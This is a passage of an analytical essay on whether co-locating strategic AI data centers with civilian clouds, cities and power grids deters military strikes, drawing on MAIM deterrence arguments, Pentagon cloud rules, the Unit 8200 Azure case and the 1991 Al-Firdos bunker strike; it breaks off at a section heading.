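# Mixing strategic AI work with civilian infrastructure as protection against attack

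## What is being protected, and from what kind of attack

Commingling means placing strategic AI work in the same buildings, cities or power systems that civilians use. Strategic AI work is training or running AI systems that a state counts on for military or geopolitical advantage. A government might commingle deliberately, hoping to deter a rival from a strike that would also hurt civilians. It might also do so without much thought, because most of the suitable computers belong to commercial companies with civilian customers. Either way, anyone who attacks the AI work also attacks some civilians, or something they rely on. The subject was largely hypothetical until March 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes these as the first documented deliberate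 strikes on commercial data centers in a military operation.

### Data centers, and what AI developers do in them

A data center is a building or campus full of networked computer servers. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe nondescript warehouses containing long halls of server racks and the equipment that powers and cools them. Most draw electricity from the local grid and keep generators for blackouts. The world has more than ten thousand data centers. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the servers, so one building may hold a bank's accounts, a delivery app and a ministry's files.

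AI data centers use far more power per square foot than ordinary data centers. They hold specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a rack of them can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 kilowatts for a rack of ordinary processors.

Developers use these chips both to train models and to run them. In training, the chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model until it performs well. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 10²⁶ calculations, spread over hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes roughly 10¹⁴ calculations per reply. By those figures, one training run needs about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies.

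Attacking a site that trains models has a different effect from attacking one that runs them. Training needs many chips working together, and a strike that interrupts it delays a model that does not exist yet. A strike on a building that runs a finished model takes away a capability already in use, but perhaps only until someone loads another copy of the model file on spare chips elsewhere. Both activities can take place at the same site, which makes it harder to target only one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, defines an AI data center as a site that may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models, and operators can divide one site among many users.

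Frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, depends on a fairly small number of very large sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks first an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic. It has about 1,037 megawatts of power capacity for computing, more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego draws on average. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and in September 2026 the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Ownership is even more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owning 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

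The sites are not secret either. Epoch AI's staff find them using satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimate a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. They think about 80% of their estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. They can do this in China too. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia at up to 286 megawatts. If a small research group can do this from public sources, an intelligence service certainly can. According to UNIDIR, the companies planned these sites as commercial premises, with strong cybersecurity and plans for natural disasters, but without considering military threats.

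This concentration may not last. Ostrovsky notes that a frontier training run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the largest US power plant generates around 7. Developers would then have to link several sites by fiber-optic cable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that gains in efficiency and in distributed training will eventually make giant data centers unnecessary for advancing the frontier. For now, a rival who wanted to set back a leading AI project would know roughly where its data centers are.

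### Why a rival might attack

The best-known account of the motive is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It argues that a state close to superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, puts its rivals' survival at risk whether or not it can control the system. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate every other state, perhaps even to neutralize their nuclear weapons. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and if every government understands this, none can expect to finish such a project undisturbed. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and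 holds that it already describes the position of the great powers.

Their proposed attacks form a ladder, from the quiet to the catastrophic:

1. Espionage. Spies or hackers read a developer's internal messages and learn what the project is doing, and where.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers tamper with the training process so that the finished model disappoints. The precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that secretly damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program.
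3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker visibly disables the cooling of the chips, or a nearby power plant.
4. Kinetic attack, which means physical force, such as missiles, against data centers or the power plants that feed them.
5. Broader hostilities. The attacker strikes many data centers, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Civilians near the project make little difference to the first two rungs, since a spy reading a company's chat messages endangers nobody nearby. They start to matter at the third rung, if the power plant also supplies a city, and they matter a great deal at the fourth. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary because easier forms of sabotage would be enough, but that depends on those methods continuing to work. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if developers became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, the whole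 deterrent would depend on missiles. Better security on the lower rungs could therefore make the presence of civilians more important.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, with China as the attacker for simplicity. He gives a probability of about 70% that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, about 60% that China will then attack the American projects, and about 60% that the United States will then back down. Each probability is conditional on the earlier claims, and they multiply to roughly 25%. The attacks he has in mind start with hacking, and he thinks each step up in violence is much less likely than the last. Mazarr, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, is more doubtful. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he objects that neither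 country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for launching an attack. Another RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state guarding a monopoly on advanced AI is more likely to attack preventively than one trying to stop a monopoly, which would put the laggard's data centers at greater risk than the leader's.

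Mazarr's point about numbers seems weaker than his point about thresholds. An attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets to shut down a country's AI industry, but might need to hit only a handful of very large sites to delay one training run. It is harder to know when to strike, and to be sure enough to accept a war with a nuclear power.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives several reasons why a foreign government might treat a private company's computers as a threat from a state: governments buy AI from companies, may develop closer ties with them in future, and may appear to have closer ties than they do. The paper cites research on Chinese military researchers who took the success of AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, although the Go-playing program was built by DeepMind, a British-based company owned by Google.

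### Before a war and during one

MAIM mostly concerns a preventive strike: an attack on an AI project to stop a future capability, made when no war is under way. The attacker has to start a conflict over a danger that may never arrive, which lawyers treat as a weak position. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, places claims of self-defense on a spectrum from anticipatory self-defense, where a state must be virtually certain who will attack, when and where, to preventive self-defense, which requires no such certainty. A strike on a model still in training would fall well toward the preventive end. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, associates the preventive approach with the "Bush doctrine", a reference to the American argument for invading Iraq because it might give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists.

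Once a war is under way, an attacker has already resorted to violence and usually wants to deprive the enemy of something it is using now. That motive doesn't depend on anyone believing in superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reports an argument by David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, that nearly every military function depends on storing, moving and processing data at scale. UNIDIR lists intelligence, surveillance, decision support and targeting among the military uses, and thinks only commercial cloud companies can currently supply computing at the scale these require. The wartime target may well therefore be an ordinary cloud data center that runs models and stores files, rather than a giant training campus.

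The two situations can overlap. Delaney considers missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects far outside today's norms, but less outlandish once fighting has broken out over Taiwan. A government that would never have started a war over a training run might target the training site early in a war over something else.

### Three ways of mixing, and three other defenses

Commingling takes three forms, and they expose civilians to different harms.

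In a shared cloud, the strategic work runs in the same building as civilian data, sometimes on the same machines. An attack may harm customers far from the explosion, who can no longer pay for things or reach their records. When the data center is near a city, fire, blast and missiles that miss can kill people who live nearby. Some people do live close to these sites. In Memphis, Tennessee, researchers found that air pollution spiked in neighborhoods near Colossus 1, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI used for training, after xAI installed gas turbines there. When the data center and the public share a grid, they depend on the same power plants and lines, so an attack on the electricity supply blacks out homes as well.

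A site can have one of these features without the others. Colossus 1 is close to homes, but xAI brought in its own turbines to power it. Satellite images show that builders cleared villages to make room for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, but Cottier and Bye think the site probably serves many kinds of users. A campus in an uninhabited area could run only a military model and still draw power from the public grid.

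If commingling protects a project at all, it does so by giving the person who decides on a strike a reason not to order it. It does nothing to stop a missile. Mazarr recommends hiding AI infrastructure, dispersing it and hardening it, all of which make an attack physically harder. The attacker cannot find the target, has too many targets to hit, or cannot break through the structure around it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a large underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and push spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it.

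Mixing is most easily confused with dispersal, because the same cloud company can sell both. An army that keeps copies of its data in four commercial data centers has spread its risk, and it would gain that protection even if no civilians used the data centers or lived near them. It has also put its data beside civilian data in four places. When such an army keeps working after a strike, it can do so because it has spare copies, and the mixing has put civilians at risk without helping it survive.

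### What the law adds, and the question that remains

The law of armed conflict limits attacks through two rules, distinction and proportionality. Under distinction, an attacker may target only fighters and military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. All other objects are civilian. Proportionality bans an attack, even on a lawful target, when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A strike that kills bystanders can still be lawful if the expected harm was not excessive.

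Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* stresses that these rules bind aggressor and victim equally, and that hostilities between two states are enough to bring them into force. A preventive missile strike would itself open such a conflict, so its planners would have to answer for starting a war and, separately, for whom they hit.

Hendrycks and colleagues want large AI data centers in remote areas, so that an attack on them would not endanger cities. Someone who wanted the data centers to survive might instead put them where an attack would do the most harm to bystanders. Which choice makes sense depends on how attackers behave, and so on whether the presence of civilians protects the AI work or mainly endangers the civilians.

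## How strategic AI work comes to share clouds, cities and power grids with civilians

Much of the mixing is unplanned. Cloud companies build near the people and fiber-optic lines they serve, and their buildings draw power from the local grid. A government that rents their servers can pay for more separation from civilians, but this usually protects against spies and hackers. A separate server keeps other customers from reading military files but doesn't protect those customers if a missile hits the building.

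### Regions, tenants and separation

A cloud company groups its data centers into regions, and customers choose a region rather than a building. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has 39 regions. According to AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*, each region has at least three availability zones, which are clusters of one or more data centers with their own power and cooling. The zones in a region are many kilometers apart but within 100 kilometers of each other, and fast links between them keep copies of the same data synchronized. An application that runs in several zones can survive the loss of one. According to the news site The Intercept, customers typically pick the closest region because distance adds delay.

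The customers who share a provider's equipment are called tenants. Often only software keeps them apart, which engineers call logical separation. Two companies' programs may run on the same server without either being able to access the other. Physical separation gives a tenant its own hardware, which might be one server, a whole building or a whole region.

The Pentagon sorts its cloud work into four impact levels, and the level affects who else may share the same infrastructure. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sets out the levels. Work classified above Secret falls under other rules.

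| Impact level | What it covers | Who else may use the building |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information that needs little secrecy | Any of the provider's customers |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Civilian customers, at some providers |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | Civilian customers at some providers, only government users at others |
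| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | The cloud itself must be for government only |

Level 5 covers national security systems, which can include systems that agencies use for intelligence, for commanding troops or as part of a weapon, under the federal definition quoted in Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview*. Microsoft reserves two regions for the Pentagon alone. It also allows level 5 work in three other regions that serve state, local and tribal governments too, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) in Azure Government*. The Pentagon's rules, as Microsoft quotes them, require physical separation from any tenant outside the federal government. In the three shared regions, Microsoft meets this requirement with virtual machines that each take up an entire physical server, so the separation can be limited to the server itself.

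Google mixes military and civilian work more closely. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* explains that level 4 and level 5 work runs in its ordinary public-cloud data centers. Software isolates the military work, keeps its data in the United States and limits which staff can provide support. The Pentagon authorized this design for level 5 in 2022, so it evidently does not require a separate building. Google Cloud has advertised nine regions and 29 data centers as open to level 5 work, and in any of them a system for commanding troops could run in the same building as a shop's website.

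DISA allows Secret information only in clouds that belong to the Pentagon or the federal government. Amazon opened a Top Secret region, cut off from outside networks, in 2014 and a Secret one in 2017. It plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for its government regions, starting construction in 2026. heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* describes those regions as physically and logically separate from Amazon's commercial cloud. The new capacity would exceed the New Carlisle campus's, the largest in Epoch AI's ranking, although Amazon will spread it over several regions. A government willing to pay can therefore keep its work separate from civilian tenants even at the scale that advanced AI needs.

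An outsider can't easily tell which data centers hold military work, and sometimes the cloud provider can't either. The Defense Information Systems Agency wants the Pentagon to hold the only keys to its encrypted files, so that a cloud company's staff can't read them. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque to the companies that run it.

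### The Pentagon's cloud contract

The Pentagon buys much of this computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). Lopez (2022) reported in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had won contracts. The four companies compete for orders worth up to $9 billion, which cover unclassified, secret and top secret work in locations ranging from data centers in the United States to ships and small islands.

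By 2025, JWCC orders had reached $2.7 billion. MeriTalk (2025) reported that George Lamb, a Pentagon cloud official, attributed about half of that to unclassified work, 30 percent to classified work and 10 percent to top secret operations, which leaves about a tenth unexplained. The unclassified work is the most likely to share buildings with civilians, though some of it may well run in government-only regions. The unclassified share of all military cloud work is probably higher, because the Pentagon at first required JWCC only for top secret work and the Air Force and others have their own cloud programs. Orders later passed $3 billion. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon officials gearing up for JWCC Next enterprise cloud program solicitation* describes plans for a replacement, due for award in early 2027, that would give the armed services access to more commercial providers.

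Section 239.7602-2 of the Pentagon's purchasing rules requires cloud companies to keep US government data in the 50 states, the District of Columbia or outlying US areas, unless it is on Pentagon premises or an official authorizes another location. As a result, when American military data is stored alongside civilian data, the civilians at risk are mostly Americans. The exception for Pentagon premises may matter more as the US Army offers its land for commercial data centers.

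When AI has to answer quickly, however, militaries put computing close to the fighting, according to Just Security, because the time data takes to travel is the main obstacle to using AI in fast-moving operations. They are thus more likely to want a commercial data center in a foreign country for running models than for storing files.

### An Israeli intelligence archive in the Netherlands

Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency, kept files abroad in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, from a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that the unit's own servers could hold the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store the calls of millions of people. After he met Microsoft's chief executive in late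 2021, engineers from both organizations built a customized, segregated area within Azure.

Leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. It is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit's archive had been used to help plan airstrikes on Gaza. Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and the Israeli army denied that Microsoft stored or processed its data.

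On September 25, 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the services it provided to the Israeli defense ministry. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had found evidence that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services. Investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own business records, because company policy barred them from opening a customer's files. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. If Microsoft needed outside reporting to find out what was on its own servers, a foreign military would not have learned it from satellite images.

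By then the data had probably gone. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the Guardian's report that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved it out of the country within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources expected it to go to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's other customers in the Netherlands had been sharing a cloud with a foreign army's intelligence archive without knowing it, and the sharing apparently ended soon after it became public.

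### Who lives near the data centers

The Pentagon's impact levels do not apply to a company that trains a model for the general market, even if the armed forces later adopt it. US forces reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's model, to speed up airstrikes on Iran, and The Intercept notes that Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips at Amazon's data center in Indiana. The government can now run Claude in Amazon's classified regions, away from civilian tenants. A strategically important model may therefore be less separated from civilian life during training than during military use.

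The number of people living near the big training campuses varies widely. The Indiana site is in New Carlisle, a town of under 2,000, but it is some 15 miles from South Bend, which had about 103,000 people at the 2020 census. OpenAI's first Stargate campus is in Abilene, Texas, a city of about 125,000. Meta chose Richland Parish, in rural Louisiana, for one of its largest projects, and the parish has about 20,000 residents. xAI's Colossus 1 is in Memphis, a city of more than 600,000.

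Ordinary cloud regions tend to be closer to people, because that is where the customers are. The world's densest cluster of data centers is in northern Virginia, outside Washington. Loudoun County, at its center, had about 421,000 residents in 2020. *Territorial Protocols*, an essay by Miller and Rearden that is fiercely critical of the industry, counts 277 active data centers in and around the county and another 122 under construction. An expanding Amazon campus there comes within a hundred feet of the Loudoun Meadows housing development. One family in the development moved into their basement to escape the noise of data centers 600 feet away. At these distances, a large explosion at a data center would almost certainly damage the houses.

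Miller and Rearden attribute Loudoun County's cluster of data centers to loose zoning and the area's closeness to Washington. Until recently, companies could build most data centers there without a public hearing or a vote by the county board. The county now collects around $576 million a year in tax from the data centers. The cluster's growth did not require a military motive, although defense contractors have offices along the same corridor.

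A government can pay for a cloud region that excludes civilian customers and still have its work done near thousands of civilians. The Intercept reports that Microsoft's two Pentagon-only regions are in Des Moines, Iowa, and northern Virginia, and that Oracle's are in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Amazon does not publish the locations of its own. Google Cloud lists its Los Angeles, Las Vegas and Dallas regions among those open to level 5 work. Companies name regions loosely, so a "Chicago" data center may be well outside the city.

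### Where the electricity comes from

An AI data center can draw on the public grid, generate its own power, or connect to a power plant next door.

Most data centers draw power from the grid. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* compares the demand of a single 100-megawatt AI data center to that of Dayton, Ohio, and notes that the Pentagon's cloud and command networks run on the same commercial power as industry. The shared equipment includes substations, transformers and high-voltage lines. Losing it could hurt a town more than the data center, since most homes have no backup generators.

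New power plants do not remove this link if they feed the same grid. In 2025 Louisiana regulators approved three gas plants totaling about 2,260 megawatts, largely to serve Meta's campus in Richland Parish. The utility Entergy will own them and connect them to its network, so the campus and the public will depend on each other's supply.

Data centers that generate power on site depend less on the public grid. On-site generation also helps operators get around shortages of grid equipment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute puts the wait for a transformer at more than two years. In Memphis, xAI ended up with both grid and on-site power. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, approved 150 megawatts of grid power for Colossus 1 in late 2024, and in 2025 the county health department permitted 15 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. A strike on the turbines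 would have little effect on the public's electricity, but it would endanger people living nearby, and a strike on the gas pipeline could cut off other users.

Building a data center beside a nuclear plant ties it to a much more dangerous facility. In 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus next to the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which can produce about 2,500 megawatts. The original plan was to draw electricity directly from the plant before it reached the grid. Federal regulators rejected a request to raise that direct supply from 300 to 480 megawatts, partly over concerns about the effect on other customers. In June 2025 the plant's main owner, Talen Energy, agreed to sell Amazon up to 1,920 megawatts, eventually delivered over the public grid. An attack that shut the plant down would cut power to both the AI campus and the public, and a badly aimed one might release radioactive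 material. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the main targeting rules, has a special rule on attacking nuclear power plants.

### Why they mix

The people who make these arrangements give practical reasons for them. Buzatu (2026) argues in *Bombing Clouds* that militaries buy from commercial cloud companies because governments can't build systems as large or advanced, or build them as quickly. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer when the JWCC contract was awarded, praised its "cutting-edge" technology and its coverage of all three classification levels. According to Lopez, the contract also offers prices at or below commercial rates. Google Cloud cites cost, speed and innovation when it markets its shared data centers to the military.

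Unit 8200 moved its data to Microsoft because Sariel wanted capacity on a scale the army lacked, although one source told +972 Magazine that this was significantly more expensive than buying servers would have been. A colleague thought Sariel was also rather taken with the word "cloud." Israeli ministries did discuss the risks of storing data abroad, but they worried about lawsuits that might force a company to hand over data or restrict its services. Nobody in the article mentions missiles, either as a threat to the archive or as something the presence of Dutch civilians might deter.

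Neither the Pentagon's statements about JWCC nor the accounts of Unit 8200's archive give deterrence as a reason for mixing. Buzatu and The Intercept both wrote about the mixing of military and civilian computing after the Gulf strikes, and neither names a state that has said it does this to deter attack. Some states may still have this motive. They would have good reason to keep quiet about it, since the law forbids using civilians to shield a military target. They would also lose little by keeping quiet, because an enemy has to be told about a threat of retaliation but can see houses beside a data center in satellite images.

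Governments' actions are better evidence, and in the American case they mostly point away from deterrence. If the Pentagon wanted civilians as cover, it would presumably put its most valuable work among them. Instead it requires government-only clouds for Secret information and puts less sensitive work in shared buildings. When the US Navy placed new JWCC orders in June 2026, DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (2026) listed resilience among the benefits and credited it to private infrastructure and dedicated connections, which mean less sharing. DISA defines the impact levels by how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. The levels don't take nearby civilians into account, so the separation is not evidence of concern for them.

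Two cases come closer to mixing for protection. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that when Russian missiles struck Ukraine's command infrastructure, Ukraine moved intelligence and targeting data to cloud systems and kept operating with little disruption. That protection came from dispersal rather than from the presence of civilians. The institute also reports that China, under a program from 2024, plans more than 300 new data centers that explicitly combine commercial and defense functions. One commentary is weak evidence for such a large claim, but if it is right, China is mixing the two by design. The institute treats this as a way to secure computing for the military rather than a way to discourage strikes.

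Governments can instead build separate data centers for military work. South Korea has a dedicated Defense Integrated Data Center, which Buzatu recommends as an example for other countries. States that mix strategic AI work with civilian infrastructure are therefore choosing to, though most seem to do so for procurement reasons. Their reason can matter a great deal in law, but an attacker risks damaging the same houses and bank records whether the government wanted them there as protection or just rented the best computers it could find.

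## How the presence of civilians changes an attacker's decision

An attacker may spare a data center because it cares about the civilians nearby, or because it worries about how the other side would respond to their deaths. It will hold back only if either concern outweighs its wish to stop the AI work, so a government that relies on civilians for protection is betting on how its enemy will weigh them.

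### A simple model

An inequality makes the bet easier to examine. It is only an illustration, since governments don't decide on strikes by formula. An attacker strikes if

p·V > K + R + w·H

On the left, p is the chance that the strike disables the project, and V is what disabling it is worth to the attacker. On the right, K is the attacker's military losses, such as aircraft and spent missiles, and R is the retaliation the attacker expects. H is the civilian harm the attacker expects, and w is the weight the attacker gives to each unit of that harm, which is zero for an attacker who doesn't care about civilians.

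Suppose H counts only deaths, and p = 0.6, V = 100, K = 10, R = 30 and w = 0.05. These numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary. The table compares a remote site, where the attacker expects 20 deaths, with a city site, where it expects 500.

| Case | Expected gain (p·V) | Expected cost (K + R + w·H) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote site | 60 | 10 + 30 + 1 = 41 | Strike |
| City site | 60 | 10 + 30 + 25 = 65 | No strike |
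| City site, V = 1,000 | 600 | 65 | Strike |
| Remote site, V = 30, attacker wants civilian harm (w = −0.05) | 18 | 10 + 30 − 1 = 39 | No strike |
| City site, V = 30, attacker wants civilian harm (w = −0.05) | 18 | 10 + 30 − 25 = 15 | Strike |

Moving the project into the city prevents the first attack, but only because the decision was close. This attacker will strike the remote site if V is above about 68 and the city site if V is above about 108, so the civilians change its decision only when V is between those values. At a lower V it would attack neither site, and at a higher V it would attack the project even in the city, so the move would endanger residents without preventing the attack.

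In the last two rows, placing the project among civilians leads to an attack instead of preventing one. An attacker who wants to hurt civilians would ignore this project in the desert, because it isn't worth attacking there, but will strike the same project in a city.

The defender could also lower p with spare copies or thicker walls. If p falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the expected gain falls to 40 and the attacker doesn't strike even the remote site. In this example, lowering p protects the project as well as putting 480 more lives at risk would.

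### When V is very large

MAIM assumes that V becomes enormous as a project nears superintelligence. If V rises to 10,000 in the example and nothing else changes, the attacker will strike unless it expects more than 119,000 deaths. That is more than the population of South Bend, the city near Amazon's Indiana campus.

An attacker that desperate may also choose weapons that make the data center's location irrelevant. The last and least likely attack on Delaney's list is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the United States. Such an attack would harm civilians everywhere, so building the data center next to them would do little more to deter the attacker.

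A government can see a great deal at stake and still decide not to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States never did so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

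*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal account of why this restraint might fail with AI. It first considers a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can fire back, D the damage if that fails, and I a fixed cost of acting. A first strike is worthwhile only if its value exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)·D) / π

With π = 0.5 and I = 10, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises this threshold from 120 to 1,020. The more destructive the war, the more a state must expect to gain before it will start one. Fear of damage deters a state because it can expect to survive if it waits. The paper then considers a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that the winner completely dominates the loser and that neither side can prevent a catastrophe by waiting alone. Under those assumptions, fear of damage no longer deters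 anyone. The paper is about rushing to build AGI rather than bombing a rival's data centers, but a government that thought waiting was fatal could reason the same way about bombing.

Not everyone expects governments to think like this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, and that destroying a rival's program may not be feasible. It also says it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. In terms of the inequality, policymakers would assign a low V, p may be low, and R is very large. Policymakers may soon take superintelligence more seriously as AI improves, but a rival's nuclear weapons will probably still deter them from attacking.

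In that case, though, the nuclear weapons are protecting the project. When V and R are both in the thousands, a civilian term of 25 rarely changes the decision. Civilians are more likely to matter when the stakes are moderate, as with a wartime strike on one of many cloud data centers.

### Baghdad in 1991

The clearest example of civilian deaths restraining an attacker is probably from the American-led war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Early on February 13, 1991, two F-117 stealth aircraft each dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on the Al-Firdos bunker in Amiriyah, a neighborhood of Baghdad. *An Analysis of the Al Firdos Bunker Strike* (West, 2020) reports that about 400 civilians sheltering there died. The White House called the building a military command-and-control center in its *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Allied Bombing in Baghdad* (Fitzwater, 1991), while Iraq called it a civilian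 air raid shelter. An engineer from the Swedish company that built it said that such bunkers had a shelter on the top floor and a communications center underneath.

The civilians inside gave the bunker no protection because the Americans didn't know they were there. West thinks the United States would probably not have judged the target worth 400 civilian lives if it had known. H in the inequality is the harm an attacker expects, so it leaves out anyone the attacker doesn't know about.

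The planners did know about the school next door, the nearby mosque and the surrounding houses, but these didn't save the bunker either. They trusted their bombs to hit only the building, and West reports that the neighborhood was untouched. Accurate weapons reduce the deaths an attacker expects, so they also reduce the protection a defender gets from having civilians nearby. If better aim cut expected deaths at the example's city site from 500 to 100, the attacker's cost would fall from 65 to 45 and the strike would go ahead.

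Arkin (1997) reports in *Baghdad. The Urban Sanctuary in Desert Storm?* that Washington insisted on approving every target in Baghdad after the Amiriyah strike. The F-117s had flown 37 strikes on the city on February 13, the most of any day in the war. From that night until the night of February 22, they hit only one leadership target in Iraq, the air force headquarters, according to Davis (2002) in *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War*.

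The deaths explain only part of this. Davis shows that the limits on bombing Baghdad were already tightening. Generals Colin Powell, the top US military officer, and Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the campaign, had canceled an attack on the city's bridges planned for February 8. On the evening of February 12, hours before the bombs fell on Amiriyah, Schwarzkopf told his air planners to hit nothing in Baghdad without his approval, but the order came too late to stop that night's missions. The remaining targets also seemed less valuable by then. Powell asked his staff what the point was of "making the rubble bounce." Commanders therefore gave up fairly little by holding back, and the restraint didn't last. The Air Force went back to bombing leadership targets in Baghdad as the ground offensive began, and on the last day of the war it dropped 21 bombs on the empty headquarters of the ruling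 Ba'ath party.

Public anger doesn't seem to have forced the change. Davis finds that public support for the war held firm, while Powell and Schwarzkopf became less willing to strike targets in Baghdad. Western broadcasters had held back the worst pictures, and West suggests that Americans might have turned against the war if they had seen them. The concern for civilian lives that affected targeting in February 1991 came mostly from a few senior officials, who may well have been thinking about how the public would react next time.

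Elsewhere, the presence of civilians did give Iraq some protection. It parked military aircraft beside historic sites and in residential neighborhoods, and West reports that the Americans recognized the tactic and spared such targets. The day after the Amiriyah strike, the Los Angeles Times' *Desert Storm* quoted an American general as saying that the allies had avoided many strategic targets in Baghdad because of the risk to civilians. But a parked aircraft is worth far less to an attacker than an AI project that might decide the balance of power.

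### Casualty thresholds

Since then, the United States has limited how many civilian casualties a commander may risk without higher approval. Human Rights Watch reported that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike estimated to cause more than thirty civilian casualties. A computer model helped planners choose the weapon, angle and time of day that would keep the estimate down. Officials eventually took a list of 24 to 28 high-risk targets to President Bush, and US forces hit 20 of them.

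A threshold of this kind leads to closer review of a strike but doesn't forbid it. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion* cites a book by the reporter Andrew Cockburn, in which an Air Force general says that commanders asked at least fifty times for permission to risk thirty or more civilian lives and always got it. The rule probably had more effect than that record suggests, because planners had already dropped or altered many strikes before anyone asked. Still, expected deaths rarely stopped a strike on an important target once it went to the top for approval.

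The limits can also vary with the value of the target. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports that commanders in the air war against the Islamic State could risk up to ten civilian casualties in some areas, depending on the time, the place and the expected gain. The riskiest missions needed White House approval. This roughly matches the inequality, in which a higher V permits a higher H.

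An attacker can also misjudge the military gain from a strike. Human Rights Watch counted fifty American air strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, none of which killed the intended person. Four of those strikes killed 42 civilians. The planners must have thought each strike had a reasonable chance of success, so they accepted civilian deaths for a gain they didn't get. An attacker who is too confident of having found the right data center could make the same mistake.

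Thresholds would do little to protect a leading AI project in peacetime. They restrain commanders who could otherwise order a strike themselves, but probably only a head of government would order a missile attack on an American or Chinese data center. They matter more during a war, when officers are working through long lists of targets.

### What survey experiments find

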